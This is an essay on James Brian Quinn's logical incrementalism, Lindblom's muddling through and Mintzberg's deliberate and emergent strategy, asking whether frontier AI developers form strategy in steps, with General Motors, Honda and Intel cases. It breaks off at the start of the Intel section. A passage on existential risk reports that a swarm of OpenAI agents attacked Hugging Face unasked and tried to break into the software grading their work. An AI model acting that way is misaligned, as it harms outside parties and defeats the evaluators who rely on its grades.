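# Logical incrementalism in corporate strategy and how well it describes frontier AI developers

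## Background: corporate strategy, small steps and frontier AI developers

Corporate strategy is the set of choices that determine a company's direction, including which businesses it enters and leaves, what it builds or buys, and where it puts its money and people over years rather than months. A car maker makes a strategic choice when it borrows heavily to build battery plants, but not when it cuts the price of a model for the summer. Management writers disagree about how companies make strategic choices. Around 1980, the American management scholar James Brian Quinn argued that executives commit in purposeful stages, under broad goals that they refine as they learn. He called this logical incrementalism.

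The companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) constantly face choices of this kind, such as how much computing power to order, how soon to train the next system, whom to sell it to and when to hold it back. Their leaders also warn that a wrong choice could do irreparable damage, which makes these firms a hard test for any account of strategy that depends on learning from mistakes.

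### The formal planning model

In the 1960s and 1970s, the leading writers on strategy and the planning departments of many large firms treated making strategy as a fixed sequence of steps. Managers first set goals, numerical where possible. Analysts then studied the firm's strengths and weaknesses and forecast its markets. Top management compared the options and chose the one that best served the goals. The divisions received budgets and targets and carried out the plan only after this choice. A tyre company that worked this way might aim for a 15 per cent return on capital, forecast demand for ten years, compare moving into truck tyres with building a plant abroad, choose the plant, and give its factory managers a schedule.

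When Quinn began to write, planning was the dominant view of strategy, and it assumed a clear divide between formulating a strategy and implementing it (Heracleous, Wawarta and colleagues, 2023, *Logical Incrementalism as a Path to Strategic Agility*). A written plan lets a board compare rival uses of the same capital and gives every division the same targets. But planning requires top managers to know what the firm wants, foresee what its markets will do and rank the options before anyone has tried them.

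### Lindblom and muddling through

Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, had already argued that people facing complicated problems cannot meet that demand. *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (Lindblom, 1959), which is about government offices rather than companies, describes an imagined administrator who must make policy on inflation. To follow the prescribed method, the administrator would list every value at stake in order of importance (full employment, reasonable business profit, the safety of small savings, avoiding a stock market crash) and then rate every possible policy by how fully it would achieve them.

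Lindblom called this the rational-comprehensive method and held that it works only on very simple problems. On larger ones, administrators lack information and time, and people disagree about how to rank values. In practice, an administrator takes a simple aim, such as keeping prices steady, and compares a few measures that differ only slightly from present policy. The administrator relies on the results of earlier small changes to pick one, and expects to return to the problem before long.

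Lindblom called this "successive limited comparisons", though it is better known by his nickname for it, "muddling through". He contrasted a "root" method, which starts from fundamentals each time, with a "branch" method, which builds on current policy. *Muddling Through*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Utah, explains that an administrator using the root method settles objectives before analysing policies, while one using the branch method does both together. For example, an official finds out how much unemployment is tolerable for the sake of stable prices by choosing between two actual budgets, without ranking employment against price stability in the abstract.

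In a 1963 book, Lindblom and the philosopher David Braybrooke named the idea "disjointed incrementalism", the term scholars now mostly use. It is "disjointed" because many parties are involved. Agencies, legislators and interest groups each push for small changes from the status quo, and each looks after something the others neglect. Policy results from their adjustments to one another, without an overall goal. Quinn kept the small steps but put executives with broad goals in charge of them.

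Lindblom saw advantages in small steps beyond saving officials time. An administrator taking a small step needs to make only a small prediction, can test it against the results, and can often correct a mistake fairly quickly. Quinn later claimed that incremental strategy keeps a firm from making large errors through over-commitment, an advantage that Heracleous and colleagues trace back to Lindblom's article. The argument holds only if a later step can repair the error.

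Critics also call incrementalism reactive, conservative and lacking in goals, and they doubt that small moves can bring about radical change or cope with a crisis that demands a large one. Heracleous and colleagues respond to the doubt about radical change with the case of NASA, which they say went through three quite different ways of operating over sixty years by accumulating small changes. Their evidence is rich, drawn from 70 formal interviews and more than 1,500 pages of documents, but it concerns a single agency, and they turned to Quinn's theory only after seeing the pattern they used it to explain. Still, the case shows that small steps can add up to a large change over decades.

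Lindblom's article reached business readers early. The economist John Kay recalls reading it as a student in a Penguin collection on business strategy edited by Igor Ansoff, one of the best-known advocates of formal planning. When Kay reopened the book years later, Lindblom's was the only article in it that people still widely cited.

### The frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. These models are programs that get their abilities from training on enormous amounts of text and other data, not from hand-written rules. Five American-owned developers matter most here, and as of December 2026 they have rather different ownership structures.

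- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT: a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).
- Anthropic, the maker of Claude: a listed company since 19 November 2026, in which a trust elects most of the board and the founders jointly control 50.1 per cent of the votes, under the terms described in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.
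- Google DeepMind: Alphabet, Google's listed parent company, owns it outright.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook: a listed company in which the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the votes.
- xAI, the maker of Grok: the rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and now runs it as a unit called SpaceXSI, as Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Bundles Grok, X, And Cursor Into New Subscription Tiers* reports.

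OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, an American legal form in which directors of a profit-making company must weigh a declared public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Control of Anthropic also rests on two individual shares. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and carries the power to appoint and remove a majority of directors. The other carries the founders' 50.1 per cent of the votes, and each of the seven founders has one vote on how to cast them. Anthropic's largest strategic shareholders are Amazon and Google, which is also one of its main rivals. Each holds more than 5 per cent after the listing, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*.

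SpaceX is also listed, having joined the Nasdaq on 12 June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Rockets Past Estimates and Fuels AI Hype*. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, still holds about 82 per cent of the votes, according to Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger* (2026). Committees of independent directors are examining the possible merger with Tesla but have not agreed to anything yet.

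Because ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders at Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, and a foundation has the final say at OpenAI, a few people at each company can set a broad direction and change it without first persuading investors. They still need investors' money. Anthropic's offering raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record, and a company that has taken that much from investors will face pressure from them when it slows down.

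### Staged release, safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Three terms recur when these companies explain how they handle danger. A safety framework is a company's published policy that ties levels of model ability to the safeguards it says it will have in place. A capability threshold is a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards, such as being able to guide someone with no laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. If tests show that a new model has reached that threshold, the company is supposed to hold it back until it has, say, filters that block such answers and better defences against theft of the model. If the model falls short of the threshold, the company might release it to a few hundred customers, watch how they use it, fix what goes wrong and then offer it to everyone, applying what it has learned to the next model's release. Releasing successive models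 in stages like this is called iterative deployment.

Developers can also act cautiously before they have a model to release. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for slowing AI development and set out steps his company had taken on its own. Scripps News reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. It had also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

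*Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, in the Spanish-language Diario TI, notes that he presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. It also reports that he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors, with an exception for safety work. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days.

### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its chance of a good future. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It would include people permanently losing the ability to decide their own affairs, even if everyone survived, but not a war that killed millions and from which societies then recovered.

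The developers raise this risk themselves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. They would rather not build it than build it in a way that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future" (reported in News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). They also warn that even a model designed to follow human wishes could be hard to control once it far exceeded human understanding.

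Amodei had been warning about AI for longer. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he thought governments, technology companies and the public were vastly underestimating what could go wrong. In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked, and had tried to break into the software that was grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's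 computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of harm.

That would be a catastrophe, but the world could recover from it. Going from there to permanent loss of control is an extrapolation, which Amodei offers as a worry without a calculation to support it. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how companies build the technology and how societies govern it, and is not fixed. This is also why he carries on, since he thinks that a halt would hand the lead to authoritarian states and that safe AI is possible. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

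Sceptics attribute such warnings to hype or to a wish for rules that would burden competitors, and Amodei acknowledges that his company has faced both accusations. The second has some merit. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety work, at what it called a "real competitive cost", and it now cites that cost as a reason for standards that would bind everyone, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) and A News report. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced his delay. One day's price proves little, though investors evidently were not alarmed. None of this makes the warnings false, and people can sincerely hold beliefs that suit them. In any case, the leaders of these companies have now said publicly that their plans must allow for an error that cannot be remedied.

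Yet they propose to deal with it in steps. Altman wants limits that rise as confidence in safety grows, though he calls this a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. Amodei proposes experiments. This seems close to Quinn's description of executives who hold a broad goal and work out the rest as they go. Do OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI form strategy that way? If they do, does a method that relies on correcting mistakes suit companies whose leaders warn of a mistake that nobody could correct?

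## Quinn's account: purposeful, staged commitments under broad goals

James Brian Quinn (1928–2012) taught at Dartmouth College's Amos Tuck School of Business and spent several years studying how large companies change direction. He claimed that top executives deliberately move in small steps. Almost any company can be described as moving in small steps, so the steps alone don't show that an AI developer fits his account.

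### Ten companies

When Quinn wrote, people were arguing over whether good general managers plan at all. His 1980 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Managing Strategic Change*, opens with the management writer H. E. Wrapp's complaint that professional managers had wasted huge amounts of time "making a religion of formal long-range planning". Quinn wanted to know what capable executives did instead, and whether it was a process others could learn or just intuition.

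Quinn studied ten major corporations, including General Motors and Xerox, and traced how each had brought about a significant change of strategy. In *Strategy Safari*, a survey of the rival schools of thought about strategy, Mintzberg, Ahlstrand and Lampel (2020) report that he interviewed the chief executives of large, successful firms. They say he began from the belief that companies do arrive at integrated strategies, and wanted to learn how. He compared his findings with the formal planning model and with the looser explanations in Lindblom's work and several other studies of gradual change. He concluded that none of them adequately explained how top managers develop their major strategies.

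Quinn published the results in stages, with an article on goals in 1977, one on the incremental process in 1978, and the 1980 article on how managers run that process. The whole study became a book the same year, *Strategies for change* (Quinn, 1980), which ends with a chapter on formal planning systems, since planning had a place in his account. *Managing strategies incrementally* (Quinn, 1982) describes the making of major strategies as fragmented, evolutionary and highly intuitive, but Quinn usually found very refined formal analysis within the fragments. A finance team might model the purchase of one company in great detail, for example, although no model had produced the decision to diversify. The overall strategy emerged as a series of deliberate internal decisions combined with outside events and slowly changed what the key managers agreed on.

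### Why strategy forms in pieces

Quinn thought of a company as a set of "subsystems", each handling one kind of strategic question. Mintzberg and colleagues give diversification, reorganisation and external relations as examples. Diversification includes buying and selling businesses, and external relations includes dealing with governments.

According to Quinn, each subsystem has its own lead times, pace and proper order of events. A company can buy a rival only when the owners are willing to sell, which may be soon or never. To sell one of its own divisions, it has to find a buyer while keeping the division's best people from leaving. A reorganisation may have to wait until someone is ready to run the new unit, or until a powerful manager retires. Legislators follow their own calendar. An annual plan would push all these decisions towards the same date, when some would be long overdue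 and others premature.

Executives therefore settle each matter when its time comes. In Quinn's view, the result is a strategy because the people at the top try to keep "a consistent pattern among the decisions made in each subsystem" in their minds. This is hard because the decisions constrain one another. If a manufacturer reorganises by region and a year later buys a firm that sells everything through one worldwide sales force, it will have to reorganise again or run the new business badly. Someone has to anticipate the second decision while making the first. Mintzberg and colleagues say that Quinn leaves the impression of strategic management "done on the run".

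### Six reasons for moving in steps

In MIT Sloan Management Review, Quinn gave six reasons why managers "consciously and proactively move forward incrementally":

- To get better information for the decision. A small pilot or a few months' wait can supply facts that no forecast would have contained.
- To cope with the different timing of the subsystems.
- To deal with personal resistance and political pressure, which any important change provokes. The head of a division that stands to lose half its budget will fight a grand announcement harder than a modest first cut.
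- To build the awareness, understanding and commitment that people need if they are to carry the strategy out well.
- To reduce uncertainty by letting the company and its surroundings respond to each other. Customers, competitors and officials react to a first step, and the company can see how they react before it takes the second.
- To make the decision itself better, by drawing in the people who know most about the matter and those who will have to carry it out, and by avoiding premature momentum or closure that might send the company the wrong way.

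These reasons do not all justify the same kind of patience. A person running a company entirely alone would still benefit from better information and from watching how customers respond, but would have no need to overcome resistance or build commitment. So a company may go slowly because it has something to learn, or because it has already decided and needs time to win others over. The two look alike from outside. An AI developer that offers a model to a few hundred customers first may be finding out whether the model is safe, or it may be getting people used to a product that it will sell to everyone whatever happens.

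The last reason is to avoid over-commitment. Once a project has a budget, a name and a few hundred staff, its momentum can keep it going after the evidence no longer justifies it. Quinn wanted executives to delay commitments of that size until they knew more.

### From vague concern to formal commitment

Quinn also described how the process usually unfolds. Mintzberg and colleagues reprint his advice to managers, adapted from a 1982 publication, as twelve steps. The example of an imaginary paper company whose packaging customers have started buying plastic illustrates how the steps fit together.

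The first signs seldom reach top managers through official reports. The paper maker's sales figures look healthy because last year's contracts are still running, but a salesman mentions that two customers have been asking about plastic film. One executive told Quinn, "Typically you start with general concerns, vaguely felt." In Quinn's view, effective managers keep up networks of personal contacts so that news can reach them without their own organisations filtering it out.

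Next they build awareness without giving orders. The chief executive asks awkward questions, talks to inventive people outside the usual channels and collects options, while deliberately avoiding irreversible commitments. Quinn gave a reason for this restraint besides not yet knowing the answer. He cited the organisational psychologist Chris Argyris, who had observed that when a company president introduced major decisions from the top, discussion became "less than open" and commitment "less than complete", even though the executives assured the president otherwise. A chief executive who announces an idea too early may therefore miss information that would have shown it to be wrong.

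Next, top managers make a few visible gestures. A chief executive can't talk to thousands of employees one by one, but can send them all a message by cancelling the refurbishment of the oldest paper mill. Top managers also make room for discussion, so that people can talk through a threatening idea until it becomes familiar. Wrapp thought a company might need months or years of this conditioning to make a radical departure.

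Then the company tries partial solutions. The paper maker buys a small film producer, licenses a coating process and sets up a joint laboratory with a customer. Executives can often get agreement to several small programmes when a broad declaration ("we are leaving paper") would meet too much opposition. Solutions to problems that first seemed unrelated may later combine into a new approach.

Executives must also widen support at the same time, using committees, task forces and retreats to involve more managers. They persuade opponents where they can and otherwise co-opt or neutralise them. In the end they choose who holds which job, which Quinn counted among their ultimate controls. These steps are openly political, and Mintzberg and colleagues observe that Quinn gave a large part of the book to such matters as "systematic waiting" and "managing coalitions".

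Meanwhile, the company keeps some money and people in reserve, because nobody can predict exactly when an opportunity or a threat will appear. It floats trial balloons, which are tentative ideas meant to attract concrete proposals. It also builds what Quinn called pockets of commitment, small groups that each have their own project and want it to succeed. If a chance comes to buy a large film business, the paper maker already has money to spend, a manager who has been arguing for film, and a short reporting line from that manager to the chief executive.

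Until this stage, executives have kept their commitments broad and tentative. They have also kept their statements of the goal vague, which helps hold the company together. As information and agreement build up, they use their authority to press for one particular version of the goal. Quinn described this narrowing mostly as a process of elimination, in which managers drop the less feasible courses until few enough remain to compare using ordinary financial analysis. He likened this to an earlier study's picture of strategic decisions as a tree, with each choice a narrower branch. If a branch fails, the company can go back towards the trunk and try another, as long as the trunk survives the failure.

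Formal commitment follows, with a budget, a structure and a public announcement. In Quinn's scheme this commitment can be very large, provided that smaller ones have prepared the way. The works he cited include *Fortune*'s 1966 article "I.B.M's $5 Billion Gamble", an account of how IBM developed a new family of computers.

Once a company has settled on a direction, it risks becoming rigid. In the last step, top managers should therefore restart the process by immediately introducing new concerns that begin to change the strategy they have just agreed on. Quinn thought this difficult but essential. He also warned that the process does not follow a straight line, since stages overlap and companies double back. By the time a strategy comes into focus, he wrote, "pieces of it are already being implemented".

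### General Motors and smaller cars

In 1978 Quinn wrote a teaching case on General Motors' move to smaller cars, *General Motors Corporation: The Downsizing Decision*, and he drew on it again in the 1980 article. The company was then the largest car maker in the world and earned most of its profit from big cars.

American buyers had begun to move away from large cars before oil prices forced them to. According to the National Academies, large cars' share of the American market fell from 71.5 per cent in 1967 to 57.8 per cent in 1972, while the share of subcompacts, the smallest class, more than doubled to 22 per cent. Quinn would have called this a vague concern. A manager could read the figures as the start of a serious shift, or as young families buying a cheap second car. Then, in October 1973, Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States and the price of crude quadrupled.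 The share of standard-size cars fell more in 1974 than in any other year of the period.

General Motors introduced its smaller cars over about four years. In the spring of 1975 it released the Cadillac Seville, which was much shorter than other Cadillacs and more expensive than most. That autumn it launched the Chevette, a subcompact adapted from a design its overseas companies already used. The full-size cars, the core of its business, followed in the autumn of 1976. They were shorter and lighter than before, with Chevrolet's version losing roughly 700 pounds. The mid-size cars shrank a year later, and in the spring of 1979 the company replaced its compacts with front-wheel-drive models.

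Much of this matches Quinn's steps. The Seville and the Chevette were partial solutions. The Seville showed whether buyers would pay a luxury price for a smaller car, and the Chevette gave the company a subcompact to sell without the cost of designing one from scratch. Unlike these two, the new full-size cars committed the company to changing its main products, because going back to the old body after retooling the factories would be expensive. Each launch also gave the company some experience of how buyers reacted before the next one, although cars take several years to develop and much of the work on the later models was already under way.

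But other explanations also fit this sequence. Car makers normally replace their models one line at a time, so a company working from a detailed master plan would also have launched its smaller cars in stages. The government also set some of the deadlines from December 1975, when Congress required each manufacturer to raise the average fuel economy of its new cars from 18 miles per gallon in the 1978 model year to 27.5 by 1985.

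It is also unclear how far General Motors' leaders changed their minds. The car-history site Indie Auto (2018) credits Thomas Murphy, who became chief executive at the end of 1974, with the foresight to shrink the company's cars after the oil crisis. It also cites the journalist Brock Yates, who judged that Murphy still thought of big cars as "sensible machines for right-thinking Americans" and of small ones as stopgaps. Yates was writing a critical book about the industry's decline. If he was right, the company made its cars smaller but its idea of a proper car changed little, and it did not get far with the last of Quinn's steps, in which leaders start to unsettle what they have just agreed.

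Quinn published the case in 1978, when the new full-size cars were selling well and no one could know how it would end. Two years later General Motors reported its first annual loss since 1921, and its front-wheel-drive compacts became notorious for recalls. A recession and Japanese competition contributed heavily to the loss, and smaller cars were surely better than none. Still, the case is weaker evidence that moving in steps produces good strategy than it must have seemed at the time.

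### How Quinn differs from Lindblom

Quinn kept Lindblom's idea that change comes in small steps but rejected his view that the steps are disjointed. Lindblom wrote in 1968 that in policy-making "continual nibbling is a substitute for a good bite". In his account many separate parties take the steps, and Mintzberg and colleagues doubt that the result counts as strategy. Quinn's executives, by contrast, have a loosely defined goal, and they choose the steps, time them and reconcile each with the others.

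One practical difference between Quinn's and Lindblom's accounts is whether anyone can refuse a step because it does not fit the overall direction. In Quinn's company, the chief executive can turn down a profitable acquisition because it leads away from where the company is going. In Lindblom's system, each party can object that a measure harms its own interest, but no one has the job of objecting on behalf of the whole. The steps also differ in purpose, since Lindblom's administrator takes them to ease a present problem, while Quinn's executive also takes them to learn more about the goal.

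The two accounts still overlap. Quinn used Lindblom's phrase "successive limited comparisons" to describe how managers weed out options. He also borrowed Lindblom's observation that every interest has a "watchdog", and noted that large companies now deliberately give different interests similar access to the top. He cited the management scholar Leonard Sayles's view that no one person ever really makes such decisions. A chief executive who bargains with enough coalitions begins to look like one of Lindblom's many parties, though a more senior one. MIT Sloan Management Review's online summary of the article calls the approach "a sort of purposeful 'muddling'", and how much "purposeful" adds depends on how far the executives really steer.

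Mintzberg and colleagues find a deeper uncertainty in the theory. Quinn's steps could be how executives learn what the goal should be, or how they manoeuvre a large, resistant organisation into accepting a goal they already have. The second reading keeps the old separation between formulating a strategy and carrying it out, which Quinn said he had left behind. He tried to combine the two readings by arguing that executives promote a vision that is still changing and improving. That is possible, and probably common, but it leaves an observer unsure what to look for. General Motors' launches would look the same whether its leaders had discovered between 1973 and 1976 that they wanted smaller cars, or had known it early and spent the time persuading the divisions.

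In both readings, the top team still designs the strategy. Others in the company supply information and objections, and may champion a project, but Quinn gave them minor roles. His account would not cover a company whose strategy came mostly from its engineers or sales force, even if that strategy developed in very small steps.

### Description and advice

Quinn both described how executives form strategy and advised them on how to do it, and he moved easily between the two. He claimed that large companies mostly form their major strategies in steps, guided from the top, outside the formal planning process. A researcher could refute this by finding many large companies whose major changes came directly from their planning departments. He also advised executives to work this way, arguing that they would do better than those who did not, and refuting that would require comparing their results.

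According to Heracleous and colleagues, Quinn thought moving in steps had enough advantages to be a standard for strategists to follow. It protects against over-commitment, and people resist small initiatives less, which makes those initiatives less likely to fail. Quinn often describes how managers work and recommends it at the same time, using phrases such as "in well-run organizations" and "successful managers". If "well-run" means working as Quinn described, his claim that well-run companies work this way is true by definition. If it means making good profits, the claim also needs evidence about companies that make poor profits.

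Later research gives Quinn's description some independent support. Heracleous and colleagues cite Moon and others, who found that companies invest more gradually the more their management groups differ in outlook, as one would expect if Quinn was right that politics slows companies down. They also cite Ansari and others, who found that companies trying to disrupt an industry have to muddle through because the businesses around them are changing at the same time. Their situation is closer to that of AI developers than anything in Quinn's sample, although the finding does not show that muddling through helps companies succeed.

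Defenders of the theory have also made it more modest. Heracleous and colleagues report that Weiss and Woodhouse reviewed the standard criticisms and found limited merit in them, because incrementalism was never meant to be the only description of how organisations decide, or the only advice on how they should. On this view, a company that changed all at once doesn't refute the theory. But this defence weakens the theory somewhat, because no case can count against it unless its defenders specify which part of what companies do it covers.

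### Crises and company size

Quinn himself set two limits on his account. The first was size. He wrote that all his findings deal only with strategic change in large organisations, and several of his reasons for going slowly depend on that. A firm of thirty people has few subsystems to coordinate and little need for symbolic gestures, since the founder can speak to everyone directly. The frontier AI developers are large by any financial measure, but some of them are young. Anthropic, founded in 2021, has probably had less time than General Motors to develop the rival divisions and settled habits that made persuasion so slow, so Quinn's political reasons should matter less there. His reasons about information and uncertainty ought to matter more, because nobody has much experience of the product.

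The second limit was that Quinn left out crises. In a note to the 1980 article, he reported that crises had occurred at some stage in almost all the strategies he investigated. He set them aside because he was studying how companies ordinarily manage change, and he added the sensible advice that crisis management should not be the focus of effective strategic management.

Quinn's decision to set crises aside is harder to defend as a way of studying how strategy forms. If nearly every change in his sample included a crisis, the study cannot show how much the patient steps achieved without one. General Motors had been losing large-car buyers for years, yet its main change came after the oil embargo. Quinn did allow for "precipitating events", outside shocks that demand some response, and held that executives could meet them with tentative moves that kept their options open. That works when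 the shock leaves time for a tentative move. His account is less clear about a company that must act at once or gets only one chance to respond. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026 after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it was acting at least partly in the kind of crisis that Quinn set aside.

### How much the interviews can show

Three features of Quinn's study weaken its advice more than its description. He chose successful companies, relied heavily on what their own leaders told him, and did not compare them with similar companies that failed or that reached a new strategy by planning.

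Studying only successful firms hides the cases in which incrementalism failed, such as companies that moved too slowly and collapsed. It also misses companies that won with one enormous bet, unless they happen to be among the ten firms sampled. Gerry Johnson, a British scholar of strategy, later studied companies whose steps each seemed reasonable but together left them out of touch with their markets. A sample of ten successes would seldom include such a company.

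The interviews raise a different difficulty. Johnson points out in *Managing change* that managers often espouse something like logical incrementalism, though they may not use the term, and warns that espousing it "does not necessarily mean they behave in such ways". Executives have reasons to remember events like this, because describing how they felt their way towards a goal, listening and adjusting, presents them as both open-minded and far-sighted. Memory can also make a step taken for a passing reason in 1971 look by 1976 like part of the design. Interviewing chief executives would also tend to give the chief executive a large role, whereas a plant manager or a union official at the same company might have credited someone else.

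Quinn began with the assumption that companies do reach integrated strategies, which adds to the problem. He found an underlying logic that tied the pieces together, and he may well have been right. But successful leaders who are asked how their decisions fitted together will usually offer an explanation, even if the decisions were not connected when they made them. A stronger test would have used documents from the time, such as board minutes, budget requests and memoranda about rejected projects, and included decisions that led nowhere.

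His evidence is therefore stronger on how companies made decisions than on whether a purpose guided them. Companies leave records of the order in which they buy businesses, build plants and launch products, so anyone can check an executive's claim that the company moved in stages. Executives at firms with large planning departments also had little to gain by admitting that the big decisions were made elsewhere, which makes the admission more believable. The guiding purpose is harder to check, and for that Quinn relied mostly on the word of the people who said they had provided it.

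## Deliberate and emergent strategy: telling guidance from a pattern seen afterwards

Checking whether a purpose guided a company's steps, as Quinn claimed, means comparing what the company meant to do with what it did. *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent* (Mintzberg and Waters, 1985) supplied the terms that management scholars still use for this comparison.

### What a company intends and what it does

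Henry Mintzberg and James Waters treated strategy as a pattern in a stream of actions, which they called the realised strategy. A retailer that opens twelve shops in small towns and none in cities has a small-town strategy, whether or not anyone chose it. The intended strategy is what the leaders planned, and some of it usually goes unrealised. If the retailer's board decided beforehand to avoid cities, its small-town strategy is deliberate. If the board wanted city shops but kept losing the leases to richer rivals, the same strategy is emergent, even if the directors later approve of it.

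A perfectly deliberate strategy would have to meet three conditions. Before acting, the leaders must have had intentions so detailed that nobody could doubt what they wanted. Practically everyone in the organisation must have shared those intentions or accepted them from above. Events must have unfolded exactly as intended, with no interference from markets, technology or politics. A perfectly emergent strategy would need consistent action with no intention behind it. Mintzberg and Waters expected to find neither in pure form, so they arranged real strategies between the two extremes. The eight types below run roughly from the most deliberate to the most emergent.

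| Type | How the pattern forms | Imaginary example |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Leaders write precise intentions and use formal controls to carry them out | A state railway builds its lines from a ten-year programme |
| Entrepreneurial | One person in control follows a private vision and can change it at will | A founder turns a toy firm towards electronics |
| Ideological | Members share a belief and act on it together | A farming cooperative refuses pesticides |
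| Umbrella | Leaders set boundaries and others choose what to do inside them | A studio head asks for cheap family films and leaves the stories to directors |
| Process | Leaders control hiring, structure and procedure, and others decide the content | A research institute picks its group leaders but not their topics |
| Unconnected | One part of the organisation goes its own way | A single laboratory takes up ceramics |
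| Consensus | People adjust to one another until they are all doing the same thing | Plant engineers copy one another's methods |
| Imposed | An outside force dictates the pattern | A parent company orders a subsidiary to stop exporting |

Quinn's executives fit the umbrella and process types best. They turned down steps that led away from a broad goal, as leaders do in an umbrella strategy, and they chose committees and held money in reserve, as leaders do in a process strategy. Mintzberg and Waters described both types as deliberately emergent, because the leaders intend to leave room for things they did not foresee.

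The fit is not exact. In an umbrella strategy, people lower in the organization do much of the discovering, whereas Quinn gave them a minor role. His executives' strategy also becomes more deliberate over time, and looks much more like a planned one by the time they formally commit to it. An observer who first looks at the company then may see only the plan and conclude that it had one all along.

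### Honda in America

In 1975 the British government asked the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to explain why Britain's motorcycle industry was collapsing. Between 1968 and 1974, the British share of the American market for medium and large motorcycles had fallen from 11 per cent to 1 per cent, while Honda's had reached 43 per cent. BCG concluded that Japanese makers had lowered their unit costs by producing huge numbers of small motorcycles at home, then used low prices to enter foreign markets and move up to bigger models. Business schools made teaching cases from the report, and in the one from Harvard, Honda appeared to have followed a clear and logical strategy.

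The management scholar Richard Pascale interviewed the Honda managers themselves. His 1984 article quoted Kihachiro Kawashima, who opened the American office in 1959, as saying he had "no strategy other than the idea of seeing if we could sell something". Takeo Fujisawa, who ran the business side of Honda, approved a budget of $1 million without discussing profits or deadlines. Kawashima's team brought four models in equal numbers and expected the larger ones to sell. But Americans rode harder and farther than the Japanese, and the large machines leaked oil and wore out their clutches. The team had been running errands around Los Angeles on the smallest model, the 50cc Super Cub, and passers-by kept asking about it. Kay (2004) adds that a student on a summer assignment came up with the slogan that made Honda respectable, "You meet the nicest people on a Honda". American sales rose from 1,315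 motorcycles in 1960 to 227,600 in 1965.

Mintzberg used Pascale's article as his main evidence against formal planning, but his case has weaknesses. Mair (1999) points out in *Learning from Japan?* that BCG gave only two short passages to Honda's arrival in America, because its report was about events a decade later. Michael Goold, who co-wrote the report, conceded that it had not examined how Honda formed its strategy. Mair also cites a company history according to which Fujisawa had intended the Super Cub for the American market from the outset. Events after 1965 also complicate the story. Honda's American sales fell in 1966 from an average of 20,000 a month to as few as 2,000, then recovered through sales of larger motorcycles, so the managers' original expectation about big machines proved right, though nearly ten years early.

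One decision fits neither version well. In the spring of 1960 the department store Montgomery Ward offered to sell 650 Super Cubs a year, about half of the motorcycles Honda sold in America that year. Kawashima refused without consulting Fujisawa. In *Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda*, Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron (2016) traced the refusal to Fujisawa's habits in Japan, where he had dropped a large and profitable customer to keep Honda from depending on that customer's production plans. They drew on an interview with the last surviving member of the founding team and on Honda's recorded interviews with Kawashima. On their reading, Kawashima did what he thought his old mentor would have done, so he was neither following an order nor simply taking any sale he could get.

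That explanation is persuasive for the refusal, although it too depends partly on memories recorded decades later. It works less well for the advertising campaign, which Kawashima at first opposed. It is better to judge the decisions one at a time. Fujisawa's new factory at Suzuka, which opened in 1960 and could mass-produce the Super Cub cheaply, looks deliberate, since he described it as an opportunity to grow into "an international Honda". The slogan came about by luck, though somebody had the sense to use it. Kay thinks only the naive would believe either BCG's account or Pascale's, and that nobody can separate luck from design even with hindsight. He is probably right about the success as a whole, but too pessimistic about the individual choices.

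Mair's sharper complaint is that strategy writers see what they want to see in Honda. He counts at least seven schools of thought that used the company as proof, several of which contradicted each other. Quinn was one of these writers. His 1991 textbook case expanded Pascale's version into an account of a company that invented from the bottom up. This fits poorly with his own theory, in which executives guide strategy.

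### Intel's exit from memory chips

Intel began as a maker of memory chips, and its best-known product was dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which holds the data a computer is working on. The Stanford scholar Robert Burgelman studied how Intel gave up that business. According to his *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's* (1991), Intel's leaders thought of it as "the DRAM company". Andrew Grove, Intel's president during the exit, recalls in a passage reproduced on the business site Commoncog that even ten years on "Intel still stood for memories".

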